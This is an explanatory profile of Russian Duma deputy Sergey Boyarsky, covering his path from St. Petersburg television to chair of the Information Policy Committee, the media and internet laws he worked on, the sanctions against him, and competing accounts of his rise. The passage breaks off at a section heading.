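# Sergey Boyarsky's career, from St. Petersburg television to chair of the State Duma's Information Policy Committee

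## Education, St. Petersburg career and first years in the Duma, to 2024

Sergey Mikhailovich Boyarsky, born in Leningrad (now St. Petersburg) on 24 January 1980, is a Russian politician from United Russia, the country's ruling party. He sits in the State Duma, the 450-seat lower house of parliament, and chairs its Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications (the Information Policy Committee). He entered the Duma in 2016, became the committee's chair on 17 December 2024 and kept the post when a newly elected Duma filled its posts on 30 September 2026.

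The committee works on the rules for Russian media and the networks that carry them. In October 2026, Boyarsky described its subjects as communications, telecoms, the mass media, personal data protection and much else, according to Кондратьева (2026) in *В Госдуме сообщили о разделе сфер работы информационного и цифрового комитетов*, a report for the state news service Vesti. Artificial intelligence now has its own committee, under another United Russia deputy, Alexander Sidyakin.

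### The Duma and its committees

Russians elect the Duma for five-year terms, called convocations. The 7th began in 2016, the 8th in 2021 and the 9th in 2026. Since 2016, every voter has had two ballots, one for a candidate in a single-member district and one for a party. In each of the 225 districts, the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. Parties that win at least 5% of the national vote share the other 225 seats in proportion to their results, and each fills its seats from a ranked list of candidates.

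Rank on a party's list matters a good deal, but it does not alone decide who enters the Duma. A list opens with a short national section and then divides into regional groups. The party's seats go first to the national candidates and then to the groups, according to the votes each group won. If a candidate near the top declines a seat, it passes down the list. Governors and other well-known officials often head a regional group with no intention of leaving their jobs, so the candidate in second or third place may take the seat.

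A bill needs three readings. Before the first, the Duma's governing council assigns it to a lead committee, which collects opinions from the government, other committees and the Duma's lawyers, and then recommends that the chamber accept or reject the general idea. For the second reading, the lead committee sorts amendments into two tables, one to accept and one to reject, and the chamber normally votes on each table as a block. The third reading approves the finished text, which then goes to the upper house and the president. Much of a committee's influence therefore lies in the second reading, when a text can change a great deal while most deputies see little more than the tables.

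The full Duma elects committee chairs, and in September 2026 it filled all 34 posts with a single resolution. United Russia got 20, the Communists five, and the LDPR, New People and A Just Russia three each, according to Российская газета's *Госдума выбрала председателей комитетов девятого созыва* (2026). Агентство «Москва»'s *Госдума избрала председателей комитетов* lists Boyarsky among the 20. Because deputies voted on all 34 names at once, the result doesn't show how much support any one chair had.

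A first deputy chair and several deputy chairs rank below the committee chair. The 9th Duma elected members to these posts on 13 October, when its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, promised that every party group, whatever its size, would have a part in committee decisions, according to the State Duma's *Избраны первые заместители и заместители председателей комитетов и комиссий Государственной Думы*. Boyarsky was first deputy chair before he became chair.

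### Education and work in St. Petersburg

Boyarsky graduated from the Northwestern Management Institute in St. Petersburg in 2002 and from the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration in 2012, according to his biographies. Both belong to the state system that trains Russian officials, and the institute is now a branch of the academy. OpenSanctions' *Sergey Mikhailovich BOYARSKIY*, an entry in a database that merges sanctions lists with registers of politicians, also lists the city's Second Gymnasium, a secondary school, and the St. Petersburg Conservatory. It gives no date or degree for the conservatory, so it is safer to treat his studies there as unconfirmed.

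Boyarsky acted in several films as a child. English-language biographies go straight from his first diploma in 2002 to his first election campaign in 2011, and list no business post with a title and dates for the years in between.

In 2011 he ran for the Legislative Assembly of St. Petersburg, the city's parliament. He seems to have lost, because the biographies mention his candidacy but never say he held a seat, and within months he was working for the city's executive branch.

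That job was adviser to Georgy Poltavchenko, who had become governor of St. Petersburg in August 2011. Biographies date it from 23 April 2012 to 18 September 2016. They also list Boyarsky as head of the television channel "Saint Petersburg" from 2012 to 2016, without giving days or months. By these dates, he held both jobs at once for about four years.

The dates may not be exact, however. The same biographies say he became a deputy on 18 September 2016, the day of the Duma election, although the new Duma did not meet until 5 October. That date was probably chosen to connect two entries in a career table, rather than taken from an order ending his appointment. The entries also do not show whether the adviser's post was a full-time job or an unpaid title that accompanied his work at the channel.

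The biographies give even less detail about the channel itself. "Head" could mean general director, chief editor or both, and the biographies do not name the channel's owner or describe anything he changed there. These details matter because running the channel was his only job before 2016 that bears directly on his later work in parliament. The biographies show that he had managed a broadcaster before he helped to write media law, but not how well he managed it or how much freedom he gave its journalists.

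### Two elections and a place on the committee

United Russia won 343 of the 450 seats in the 2016 election, with 203 from districts and 140 from its party list. In 2021 it won 324, with 198 from districts and 126 from the list. Boyarsky won a seat both times.

Boyarsky almost certainly took his seat from the party list in both elections. His biographies give his constituency as St. Petersburg, which fits a regional group on the list but not a single-member district, since the city had eight of those in both elections. Biographies of Alexander Khinshtein, his predecessor as chair, name the districts Khinshtein won. Boyarsky's biographies leave out his rank in the regional group, so it is hard to tell whether the party gave him a safe place or he moved up because someone above him declined a seat. In either case, St. Petersburg's voters were choosing a party that had already set the order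 of its candidates.

Between 2016 and 2019 he was listed as an author or co-author of 21 bills and amendments. This total doesn't show how much legislation he wrote, because it counts amendments to other people's bills the same as whole bills. Duma bills also often have many co-authors, and a co-author may have drafted the text or only signed it.

By June 2022 Boyarsky was first deputy chair of the committee, the title Interfax's *Russian bill on extrajudicial closure of media outlets for publishing fake reports* gave when quoting him. This is the only firm date for his rise within the committee before 2024. It is less clear when he joined and whether he was an ordinary deputy chair first.

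Boyarsky served under two chairs of the Information Policy Committee. Leonid Levin of A Just Russia held the post until January 2020, when Khinshtein, a former journalist from Boyarsky's own party, United Russia, replaced him. Khinshtein left the Duma on 11 December 2024 to run the Kursk region, and Boyarsky became chair six days later.

### The 2021 amendments on quotation

A short set of amendments to the mass media law best shows Boyarsky's work in these years. He wrote them in May 2021 with Yevgeny Revenko, a United Russia deputy who had also come from television, and they changed the rules on quoting other outlets.

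Article 57 of that law lists the cases in which journalists and editors are not liable for spreading false information. Under its exemption for quotation, an outlet that reproduces another outlet's report word for word is not liable for errors in it, provided the original outlet can be identified and held to account. Interfax's *Journalists in Russia could be banned from reprinting fake stories* (2022) describes the clause this way, as it stood eleven months after the amendments. Such a rule is practical because a regional news desk cannot recheck every line of an agency report before running it, and a person wronged by the report can seek redress from the agency.

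The exemption had carried a similar condition since the law's first version in 1991. The 2021 change applied the condition to the original outlet's editor-in-chief, so an outlet is now liable for what it quotes if nobody can identify that editor and hold them liable.

Suppose a newspaper in Kazan quotes a report word for word and a court later finds the report false. If the report came from a Moscow daily with a registered editor, the daily is liable and the Kazan paper is not. But the Kazan paper is liable, as though it had written the words itself, if it quoted a site that names no editor. The difficult case is a site whose editor is named but lives abroad. A journalist can look up the name before publication, but has to guess on deadline whether a Russian court could hold that editor liable. A cautious paper would stop quoting such outlets, even when their reports are true.

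Without the rule, somebody could plant a falsehood on an anonymous site, have a respectable newspaper repeat it, and leave the injured person with nobody to sue. But a deputy concerned only with that trick could have limited the rule to sites that hide who runs them. The test also depends on whether the editor can be held liable, so it covers more sources and makes the outlet that quotes them liable.

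Boyarsky and Revenko's amendments appeared unexpectedly, and parliament adopted them without debate. The reception outside parliament was harsher. The independent news site Mediazona put the quotation "the legal incompetence is astonishing" at the top of its report on 19 May 2021. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a deputy from the majority could change a basic working rule of Russian journalism.

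The exemption was challenged again within a year. On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a new bill proposed to make journalists responsible for reprinting falsehoods about Russian troops abroad and material that discredits the army, even if they were quoting a registered Russian newspaper with a known editor. This went well beyond the 2021 amendments.

In *Proposed Russian legislation threatens to shut down all independent media* (May 2022), the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, called on the Duma to withdraw draft legislation that would impose liability for republished material and allow an outlet's registration to be cancelled without a court order. The group expected the legislation to lead to arbitrary closures and more prosecutions of journalists for sharing information.

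By the end of June, Boyarsky, the committee's first deputy chair, was explaining the closure provisions to the press. He said that under the first version, an outlet would in effect close as soon as it lost its licence. Under the version for the second reading, after a first violation the prosecutor general or a deputy would ask Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, only to suspend the outlet, for no more than three months. Outlets would have "a right to a mistake", Interfax reported.

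The committee stage softened the bill, since a three-month suspension is considerably less severe for a small newsroom than immediate closure. But it did not address the main objection, raised by the Committee to Protect Journalists, that a prosecutor and a regulator could take the first action without a court.

### The party branch and sanctions

In December 2021, three months after his re-election, Boyarsky also became head of United Russia's branch in St. Petersburg, his home city. Russian media reported his appointment on 3 December, some of them identifying him in the headline as the actor Mikhail Boyarsky's son. By 24 December the branch had elected him its permanent secretary. He held the post alongside his committee work in Moscow.

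Boyarsky had given up the leadership of United Russia's St. Petersburg branch by the autumn of 2026. Фонтанка.ру's *Бельского переизбрали руководителем петербургской «Единой России»* (2026) reported that the branch's conference re-elected Alexander Belsky as leader on 16 November. Belsky had become speaker of the city's Legislative Assembly in 2021. Since this was a re-election, the handover came earlier, but its date is uncertain, so it is unclear whether Boyarsky led the branch and chaired the committee at the same time.

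Foreign governments sanctioned him in 2022, along with most of the Duma. Britain listed him on 11 March in a batch of 386 deputies. Its stated reason, reproduced in Lursoft's *Sergei Mikhailovich BOYARSKY*, is that he voted to ratify Russia's treaties of friendship with the self-proclaimed Luhansk and Donetsk People's Republics in eastern Ukraine. In the British government's view, he thereby endorsed President Putin's decision to recognise the two as independent states and supported a policy that threatened Ukraine's territorial integrity. The statement refers to one ratification law "and/or" the other, so it does not specify which vote applies to any individual deputy. In March 2023 Britain also barred British firms from setting up or running trusts for his benefit.

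The US Treasury followed on 24 March 2022 with sanctions on the Duma itself and 328 of its members, in a package that also covered Russian arms makers and the head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The American grounds were broader than the British ones because they rested on the deputies' position as Russian state officials, not on a particular vote.

The European Union and Swiss listings cite an earlier vote, on the February 2022 resolution in which the Duma asked Putin to recognise the two republics. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Ukraine have also listed him. Ukraine may have done so first, well before the others, since one reference number in the OpenSanctions entry apparently refers to a Ukrainian decree of 2019.

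These Western governments do not mention media law, the committee or the party branch in the grounds they give. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Alexei Navalny founded, does include his posts in its unofficial list of "war enablers". It identifies him as the committee's first deputy chair, secretary of the St. Petersburg branch and a member of United Russia's General Council, one of the party's national governing bodies.

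## Election as committee chair and the record since December 2024

### Khinshtein's move to Kursk

The chair of the Information Policy Committee fell vacant after President Putin picked its holder, Alexander Khinshtein, on 5 December 2024 to replace Alexei Smirnov as governor of the Kursk region. Ukrainian forces had occupied part of the region that August, and by the autumn displaced residents were protesting over late payments and housing certificates. Smirnov had been governor for barely 200 days. "Crisis management is in demand there now," Putin told Khinshtein, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Replaces Head of Partly Occupied Kursk Region* (2024), and he pointed to Khinshtein's two years as an adviser to the director of the National Guard.

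Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters it was impossible to say yet whether Khinshtein, the new acting governor of Kursk region, would serve only through the crisis or stand for election, according to Interfax's *Khinshtein appointed acting Kursk region governor due to need for crisis management*. The committee needed a new chair either way, because a Duma deputy cannot also govern a region. Khinshtein's term as a deputy ended on 11 December, and he won the governor's election the following September with 86.9% of the vote.

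The Duma elected Boyarsky in his place on 17 December 2024. Under the chamber's rules, party groups nominate committee chairs, and a candidate needs a majority of all 450 deputies, or 226 votes. The post was in United Russia's share of the chairs, so that party made the nomination, and it had enough deputies to elect its candidate without outside votes. The party therefore almost certainly settled the matter before the chamber voted. Biographies record the date of the vote but no tally.

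### What a committee chair can do

A chair calls the committee's meetings, draws up the agenda and presides. When many bills are waiting, the agenda determines which ones the committee considers first, and a bill left off it stalls without being rejected.

The chair has more to do between the first and second readings, when he organises the sorting of amendments and deals with the ministries and party groups that want changes. He or a colleague then defends the result in the full chamber. His power is limited because he has one vote in the committee, like any other member, and the Duma's governing council decides when a bill reaches the floor. However, amendments to the Duma's rules have expanded the powers of committee heads, according to *Статус председателей парламентских комитетов в Государственной Думе VI-VIII созывов* (Zaripov, 2025).

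Drafts can also reach the committee before they are formally bills. In late October 2026 it emerged that Roskomnadzor had sent Boyarsky's committee a draft that would require social networks to identify users who are minors. The regulator also proposed limits on how long children under 14 may spend online, according to *Сергей Боярский — о том, как обезопасить ребенка в интернете* (2026) in parliament's own newspaper, Парламентская газета. Roskomnadzor cannot introduce bills in the Duma itself, so it needs the government, a deputy or someone else with that right to do it. A committee chair who likes the idea can find a sponsor or become one.

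The post also brings publicity. In the months before Khinshtein left, he was "almost more visible" than the Duma's speaker, according to The Bell's *PR man appointed Kursk governor*. Journalists ask the chair about nearly anything that happens to the Russian internet, whether or not a bill is involved. Boyarsky has answered often, and these answers make up a good part of his record since 2024. They should be distinguished from legislation, because the government and the regulator make many of the decisions he explains.

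Anton Gorelkin, also of United Russia, is the committee's first deputy chair and kept that post on 13 October 2026, according to Ведомости's *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026). The Duma filled 80 posts of first deputy chair and 85 of deputy chair that day, Российская газета reported, so more than a third of all deputies now hold one of these two titles, while only 34 chair a committee.

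### Films and "traditional values"

The main legislation with which Boyarsky has associated himself as chair concerns films. It comes in two parts, and his role differs between them.

The first is a law of July 2025, in force since 1 March 2026. A film needs a distribution certificate from the Culture Ministry before Russian cinemas can show it. The law added a ground for refusing or revoking a certificate: that the film contains material which discredits traditional Russian spiritual and moral values or promotes their rejection. The law amended the general statute on information as well as the one on cinema, so it also provides for monitoring social media for such works and restricting access to them.

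The values come from Presidential Decree No. 809, which lists 17. Some, such as life and human dignity, are hard to object to but difficult to apply to a screenplay. Serious films often question others, such as patriotism, a strong family, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

Boyarsky defended the law on 2 December 2026 in the press centre of Парламентская газета. He said enforcement would rest above all on common sense. He wanted many kinds of film, including adventures and melodramas, and did not object to bad characters or bad examples, but "the main thing is that the conclusions should be bright." He added that the authorities did not want to force film-makers into a narrow frame, but had to make clear what was forbidden and warn of the consequences.

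These two aims conflict. A producer deciding today whether to finance a script needs to know what an official will think of the finished film in two years, and common sense is a poor guide. Take a film about a corrupt officer who is never caught. One official might see an indictment of corruption and another an insult to service to the fatherland. Boyarsky's test of a bright conclusion would count against the film, although the ground for refusal concerns a film's content and doesn't mention its ending. If officials adopted his reading, it would protect films in which vice is punished but leave tragedies and satires at risk of refusal. The newspaper's account names no film that had lost its certificate in the nine months since the law took effect, so it is hard to judge how strictly the ministry applies the law.

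Boyarsky does not appear to have written this law. His biographies mention it as background to a later bill and do not name him as an author, so it belongs with the measures he has promoted.

Boyarsky and several other deputies proposed the second part on 18 December 2025. Their bill, No. 1101893-8, would amend the Code of Administrative Offences, which sets penalties for non-criminal offences, to introduce fines for distributing audiovisual works that contain the same kind of material.

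Supporters of the July law would understandably want this, because refusing a certificate works against a distributor who applies for one but does little to someone who puts a film online without asking. A fine reaches that person too. It also makes the law's vagueness riskier for distributors. A wrong guess about the values already keeps a film from being released under the certificate rule, and under the bill the distributor could face a penalty as well. A cautious online service would probably drop doubtful titles from its catalogue before anyone complained.

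The bill's progress since then is uncertain. Boyarsky's remarks of December 2026, as the newspaper reported them, concern the certificate rules and do not mention fines. This suggests but doesn't prove that the bill had not yet become law.

### Children, messengers and internet access

Child safety and fraud prevention have been the justification for much of the other regulation in his committee's field. In June 2026 Putin signed a second package of anti-fraud measures, known as "Antifraud 2.0". One measure creates "children's" SIM cards. Parents can tell the mobile operator that a child will use a card, and the operator then filters content by age. Boyarsky's role in the package is unclear, but he spoke about it publicly, and the law was the starting point for an interview on children's online safety that Parlamentskaya Gazeta scheduled for 2 December.

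Roskomnadzor's draft on minors would go further than the SIM cards, because it would not depend on a parent's choice. A social network cannot tell which users are under age without checking all of them, so a duty to identify children could easily extend to everybody. That would create a large new store of personal data, and data protection is also part of the committee's remit.

The same interview was to cover the danger of foreign messengers. A Russian law of June 2025 provided for a national messenger, and the government chose Max, an app from the Russian internet company VK. Since September 2025, sellers have had to pre-install it on new phones and tablets. In August 2025 Roskomnadzor began restricting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that fraudsters and saboteurs used them. WhatsApp replied that Russia was trying to block it because it offers people secure communication that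 the government cannot read. Critics of Max fear that a state-backed messenger will make it easier for the security services to read what people write.

Boyarsky chaired the committee responsible for communications throughout this period, and warnings about foreign apps are part of his public message, but his role in shaping the policy is less clear. The regulator imposed the restrictions on calls without a vote in the Duma, and it is unclear what he contributed to the text of the law on the national messenger. Max had not entirely replaced its rivals by October 2026, when the state news service Vesti was still inviting readers to follow it on Telegram as well as on Max.

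In July 2026 he also defended cuts to mobile service and the internet. He told Vesti that everyone was waiting for them to ease, but that security was the only consideration while an enemy was looking for any chance to strike. He said he had just spent a whole weekend at his dacha without a connection and understood how unpleasant it was. He asked people to be patient and to unite around the idea that human life comes first.

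This argument has merit because mobile networks can help guide drones. But it justifies a local shutdown during an attack better than a long one over a wide area, and people cannot tell from an appeal for patience which kind they are experiencing. Boyarsky gave no date or condition for lifting the restrictions. He may have had none to give, because a committee chair does not decide when to shut off a network.

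On 29 August, Boyarsky said that Wikipedia "continues not to comply with demands" under Russian law and regularly receives fines, according to Фонтанка.ру. He was commenting on the enforcement of existing law and did not propose a new bill. The dispute was already several years old. Russian courts have repeatedly fined the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, for refusing to delete material that Russia bans, including articles on the invasion of Ukraine. The foundation openly refuses because it considers the demands illegitimate. When it appealed against one such fine in 2022, it argued that the articles rested on verified sources and that removing them would violate people's right to knowledge and free expression.

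A day later he told the news agency TASS that Russians should be weaned off using VPNs constantly because it is unsafe, according to Парламентская газета's *Боярский призвал не злоупотреблять VPN-сервисами* (2026). VPNs route a user's traffic through another server, often abroad, and so open sites that Russia has blocked. They can be unsafe, as the owner of a dishonest VPN can see a good deal of what its customers do. But many people leave a VPN on because so many of the sites they want are blocked, and blocking more sites gives them more reason to do so.

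He does not back every restriction that people attribute to the authorities. Парламентская газета also reported that he had denied plans to block Steam, the online shop for computer games. Such denials are also part of the chair's job, since rumours about popular services can spread quickly and he is an obvious person to ask.

### Keeping the seat and the chair in 2026

Boyarsky's first term as chair ended with the 8th Duma, and he had to win a seat again in the September 2026 election before he could serve a second. In St. Petersburg, where turnout was 54.31%, United Russia won seven of the eight single-member districts and the Communists won one, according to Парламентская газета. Only three of the winners, Alexander Teterdinko, Nikolai Tsed and Vitaly Milonov, had sat in the outgoing Duma. The five newcomers included the president of the city's judo federation and the head of the local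 branch of the Popular Front, a pro-Kremlin movement.

Boyarsky was a sitting deputy and was not one of those three, so he did not win a district in the city. He almost certainly returned through the party list, as he seems to have done in 2016 and 2021, but his place on it is again uncertain.

The list, which United Russia approved in June, favoured people in his position. According to Коммерсантъ's *«Паровозы» и пассажиры* (2026), the Duma's current leaders had a good chance of re-election, with a few exceptions. The headline, "Locomotives and passengers", is Russian political slang for well-known people who head a list without wanting a seat and the candidates who get in behind them.

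On 24 September, after the vote but before the new Duma met, the party's chairman, Dmitry Medvedev, held a joint meeting of two of its governing bodies, the Bureau of the Supreme Council and the General Council, and read out its candidates for committee chairs. Boyarsky was proposed for his old post, according to РИА Новости's *В ЕР предложили Боярскому пост главы комитета по информационной политике* (2026). The Duma first met on 30 September and elected him that day in a single vote that filled all 34 chairs.

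Reappointment was common that day, though it depended on the party. The Communists and A Just Russia kept all their chairs, while the LDPR and New People replaced all of theirs. According to Российская газета, five of United Russia's 20 chairs were newcomers, including an admiral at the defence committee. One more headed a committee with no previous chair, and the other 14 kept their posts. Boyarsky's return therefore shows that the party was content with him, but it does not distinguish him from most of its other chairs.

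### A separate committee for artificial intelligence

Boyarsky returned to a slightly different post. The number of committees rose from 32 in the 8th Duma to 34 in the 9th. One was added by splitting the large committee on constitutional law and state-building, which had a heavy workload. The other is the Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Alexander Sidyakin, who had run United Russia's central executive committee, which manages the party's daily work.

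Vesti reported that Sidyakin's committee will deal with the regulation of AI, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned systems. Boyarsky's committee kept its other subjects and its full name, which still includes "information technologies". His loss may have been smaller than it looks from the new committee's list, because other committees already had a claim to marketplaces, which also involve trade, and to drones, which also involve transport.

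AI is a clearer case, because the 8th Duma had no committee for it and Boyarsky's was the closest fit, since its title covered information technologies. The subject had become urgent by the end of that convocation. A bill to support Russian AI products passed its first reading on 7 July 2026, and a few days later deputies were planning to rework its copyright provisions, according to headlines on Vesti. It is uncertain how much of this work Boyarsky's committee did. If the bill was still waiting for its second reading when the new Duma met, whichever committee now leads on it will sort the amendments and shape the copyright rules.

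Boyarsky had strong views on AI while it was still within his committee's remit. "We must not forget that this is, first and foremost, a military technology," he told a forum on 5 December, probably in 2025, according to TASS's *AI is a military technology, not a toy*. He called images and deepfakes toys by comparison, and described work on AI as a matter of sovereignty and national security. This view places AI well beyond media policy, which makes a separate committee for it easier to justify.

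Boyarsky welcomed the change when Vesti asked him about it on 11 October 2026. He said that developing and introducing AI was a large task for the state and that it was right to give the legislation to a separate committee. He expected some overlap because AI "penetrates every sphere", but said he was convinced that the two committees would work well together and strengthen each other's positions. His remarks are weak evidence of his private view, because a chair from the governing party could hardly have said much else in public about a decision his party had just voted through.

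His prediction about overlaps is easier to accept. A bill requiring broadcasters and social networks to label video made with AI, for example, would cover a technology now under Sidyakin's committee and outlets still under Boyarsky's. A bill on training AI models with Russians' personal data would also involve both committees. In each case the Duma's governing council would have to choose a lead committee, and the other would only send in its opinion.

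## Competing explanations of his rise and influence

Boyarsky had relevant experience, a famous surname and the backing of the party that controlled the appointment. Accounts of his career differ over which of these was decisive. The answer also affects how much influence he is likely to have, because a chair who owes his post to his party has less freedom to disagree with it than one with his own following.

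### The case for each explanation

The argument that Boyarsky rose through experience rests on the order of his posts. He ran a television channel for about four years and then sat in the Duma for eight, including at least the last two and a half as the committee's first deputy chair. Zaripov describes Duma committees as bodies formed mainly on a professional basis. Alexander Shustrov (2026) gives a general argument for forming them this way in *Электоральный аспект назначений депутатов в комитеты Государственной Думы Российской Федерации*. Ministry officials usually know more about a bill than the deputies who vote on it, and specialist committees help parliament catch up. On this view, a former broadcaster belongs on the committee that writes media law, and its first deputy chair is the natural successor when the chair leaves mid-term.

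According to *Theft, mistresses, and U.S. passports*, by the investigative outlet The Insider, Boyarsky built his political career "thanks to the networking help of his father", the actor Mikhail Boyarsky. This explanation is most plausible for 2012, when Boyarsky, with no earlier management post on record, became both an adviser to the governor and the head of a television channel. Management experience cannot explain these appointments, because he gained it at the channel.

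Political scientists make the argument for party placement about deputies in general. Alexander Kynev writes in *Государственная Дума РФ VII созыва* (2017) that in 2007 and 2011, when every deputy was elected from a party list, a candidate needed above all an arrangement with the party's federal officials and the people around them. When single-member districts returned in 2016, local support gained weight in half of the seats. The number of list seats also halved, which made a good place on the list harder to get.

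Parties also control committee posts. In *Между контролем и дисциплиной* (2024), Ilya Pomiguev and Nikita Zaripov describe a package agreement under which party groups divide the leading posts at the start of each convocation. In September 2026 United Russia nominated 20 chairs, according to Life.ru's *ЕР предложила Толстого, Головина и Боярского на посты глав комитетов Госдумы* (2026), and it then received 20.

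### Votes under his own name

Boyarsky does not appear to have won a public election in which voters chose him by name. His first campaign, in 2011, was for the St. Petersburg Legislative Assembly, which filled all 50 seats from party lists. He almost certainly entered the Duma from a party list all three times. Российская газета reports that United Russia's list received 39,118,497 votes, or 58.21%, in 2026. Voters could not change his position on that list.

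He has won votes by name only where United Russia had the majority, in its own St. Petersburg branch and in the Duma.

Boyarsky's seat depended on the party, but half the Duma enters from party lists, so this doesn't explain why the party wanted him in particular. A trend Kynev found may help explain it. He counted 11 journalists and media business figures in the Duma that met in 2016, up from six in the previous one, and within United Russia the number rose from three to nine. He attributes the increase to a shortage of well-known candidates, which worsened as the authorities tried to reduce the political influence of independent business. Television presenters, athletes and cosmonauts are already well known because of their work.

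Kynev does not discuss Boyarsky, and viewers are much less familiar with the head of a channel than with its presenters. But Boyarsky's surname was known across Russia, so it could have helped him even if his father never asked anyone for help. That would make the family and party explanations hard to separate. How much the name helped would depend on his place on the list, since the ballot paper prints only the top three names in each regional group.

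### The paths of other chairs

United Russia's committee chairs have reached their posts by different routes. Among those elected in 2026, Агентство «Москва» lists former energy minister Nikolai Shulginov at the energy committee and former sports minister Oleg Matytsin at the sports committee. Others came from the navy and the party's own management. Boyarsky's promotion from first deputy chair was at least as orderly as any of these, and he had spent longer in parliament than some of the other chairs.

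Experience is a good explanation here, but it doesn't explain why one qualified colleague would be chosen over another. Yevgeny Revenko, Boyarsky's co-author in 2021, had much the same background.

Shustrov's own research shows that competence is only one influence on which committee a deputy joins. He took the first committee assignments of 209 deputies in the 7th Duma and compared committees that can direct benefits to particular places, such as those on farming and transport, with others, such as those on health and education. Winning a district seat rather than a party-list seat raised the probability of joining a committee of the first kind by 19.5 percentage points on average, while a deputy's field of education made no difference.

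Shustrov's sample did not include the Information Policy Committee, and he studied members rather than chairs. He also left out "high policy" committees, such as defence and foreign affairs, because he expected appointments there to depend on a deputy's reputation and ties to the executive. A committee that regulates the news media during a war may resemble those committees more than it resembles the ones on farming or health.

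Hard work may have helped Boyarsky stay in parliament. Anton Shirikov (2021), in *Who gets ahead in authoritarian parliaments*, studied deputies who served between 2004 and 2016 and found that those who put more effort into legislative work were more likely to keep their seats. Effort did not improve their chances of getting a job in the executive, which seemed to depend on previous work or personal ties. Khinshtein's move to Kursk fits the finding about executive jobs, since Putin pointed to his time at the National Guard. Chairing a committee is more than keeping a seat but is not an executive job, so Shirikov's results don't settle whether Boyarsky earned the post by his work.

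### Evidence of an intervention

The Insider reports no specific act by which the family advanced Boyarsky's career, such as the actor asking an official for a favour or somebody creating a post for his son. Such an act would be the best evidence for the family explanation. The Insider supports the explanation with the detail that in the 1990s the family lived in the same building as Anatoly Sobchak, then mayor of St. Petersburg. Sobchak cannot have arranged Boyarsky's first known political appointment, because he lost office in 1996 and died in 2000, twelve years before it. The family may have met people through Sobchak who later rose, as Putin had worked in his administration, but The Insider does not trace any such link to a job.

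Informal help rarely leaves documents, so the lack of a known intervention is only moderate evidence that none occurred. Still, The Insider's claim about how Boyarsky's career began remains an assertion. The claim is weaker still as an explanation for December 2024, when he was already senior enough to be an ordinary choice for committee chair.

Family ties are also common in the Duma. Proekt, another Russian investigative outlet, counted 372 deputies out of 443, or 84%, whose relatives were active in public service or state-related business. Something that most deputies share cannot explain why one of them becomes a chair. However, the count is broad and includes deputies who gave help rather than received it, by hiring relatives as their own assistants.

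Proekt's narrower group of "direct heirs" has only 15 people across both chambers of parliament, each with a parent who had been a deputy or senator. One of them, Soltan Uzdanov, aged 25, won the seat in the North Caucasus republic of Karachay-Cherkessia that his father's death had left vacant in 2023. Mikhail Boyarsky had no seat to pass on to his son, and his fame as an actor is a much less direct advantage.

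### How much a chair decides

Zaripov studied the standing of committee chairs by examining how often they sponsored bills in the 6th to 8th convocations, on what subjects and with what success. He then used 5,810 bills to build networks connecting deputies who had sponsored the same bill.

Some of his measures describe the whole network. Density is the share of the 101,025 possible pairs in a chamber of 450 deputies that are connected. Modularity is high when deputies split into clusters that sign mostly among themselves. Other measures describe a deputy's place in the network. Degree centrality rises with the number of colleagues a deputy has signed with, while betweenness centrality rises when the shortest chains connecting other deputies run through that deputy. Suppose media specialists and finance specialists sign only within their own groups, except that one member of each group also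 signs with the same chair. That chair has only two partners but very high betweenness, because every chain between the groups passes through him.

In the 6th Duma, chairs mainly signed bills in their own committee's field and were about as central as deputies in other committee positions. In the 7th and 8th, most chairs signed more often and on subjects outside their field. By the 8th, they scored higher than other deputies on both degree and betweenness. Modularity fell over the same period, meaning that the clusters became less distinct.

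This is good evidence that chairs became more important in proposing laws, but weaker evidence that they decide what the laws contain. Deputies may want a chair's signature because it helps a bill pass, or the chair may be signing something the leadership has already agreed. Co-authorship also doesn't reflect the sorting of amendments before the second reading, when a chair can influence a bill a great deal without putting his name on it.

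Until January 2020, deputies could also add their names to a bill after someone else had introduced it, though Pomiguev and Zaripov show that the Duma had been narrowing this right since 2017. Boyarsky's 21 bills and amendments date from 2016 to 2019, so he may have signed some of them after they were introduced. That makes the total an even poorer guide to how much he wrote.

Zaripov published his study in 2025, so it can cover at most the first months of Boyarsky's time as chair. Its account of the 8th Duma mostly describes chairs like Khinshtein. Zaripov also stresses that every chair has a personal strategy in lawmaking. Boyarsky inherited a stronger post than the chairs of the 6th Duma had, but the study does not show how he used it.

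Kynev gives reasons to think that any individual deputy has less power. In November 2016, a few weeks after Boyarsky entered the Duma, United Russia's group set up a coordinating council to review bills before its members introduced them. The council could support a bill, send it back for more work or decline to support it. Its chair, Andrei Isaev, said it could not stop a deputy from introducing a bill anyway, but asked what the point was of a bill that the group would not vote for.

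Later controls included docking deputies a sixth of their monthly salary, about 60,000 roubles at the time, for missing a sitting without good reason. Kynev argued that compulsory attendance without the freedom to vote independently turned deputies into highly paid extras. He thought an ordinary Duma member had less practical influence on the authorities than a well-placed deputy in a regional parliament, while the Duma's leaders had become more influential. He also thought United Russia's group contained real conflicts, for example between business owners and public-sector employees, which might surface if the Kremlin allowed it or the system weakened.

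Pomiguev and Zaripov found that this discipline had become part of the chamber's rules. Since May 2017, deputies have had to notify their party group before introducing a bill, and the speaker can decline to register the bill if they do not. They conclude that power has moved to a few leaders, in effect the members of the Duma's governing council. Committee chairs attend that council but have only an advisory vote.

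Boyarsky was an ordinary first-term deputy when Kynev wrote, so "extra" may describe his position then better than his position now. But the controls suggest that in a party group this disciplined, a surprising change that passes without debate probably already has the leaders' consent. The quick passage of the 2021 amendments on quotation may therefore be weaker evidence of what two deputies could achieve than it looks.

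The rules also affect the form of the bills he proposes as chair. Kynev reports that since March 2017 changes to the Code of Administrative Offences have required a separate bill. This probably explains why Boyarsky and his colleagues proposed fines for films separately from the law on distribution certificates.

He can also propose measures that others would have to carry out. The Insider reports that he suggested labelling critics of the state-backed messenger Max as "foreign agents", a status that imposes reporting duties and bars people from many kinds of public work. The Justice Ministry decides who receives it, but a chair's suggestion may still frighten critics because they cannot know whether the ministry will act on it.

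### Business interests on the committee

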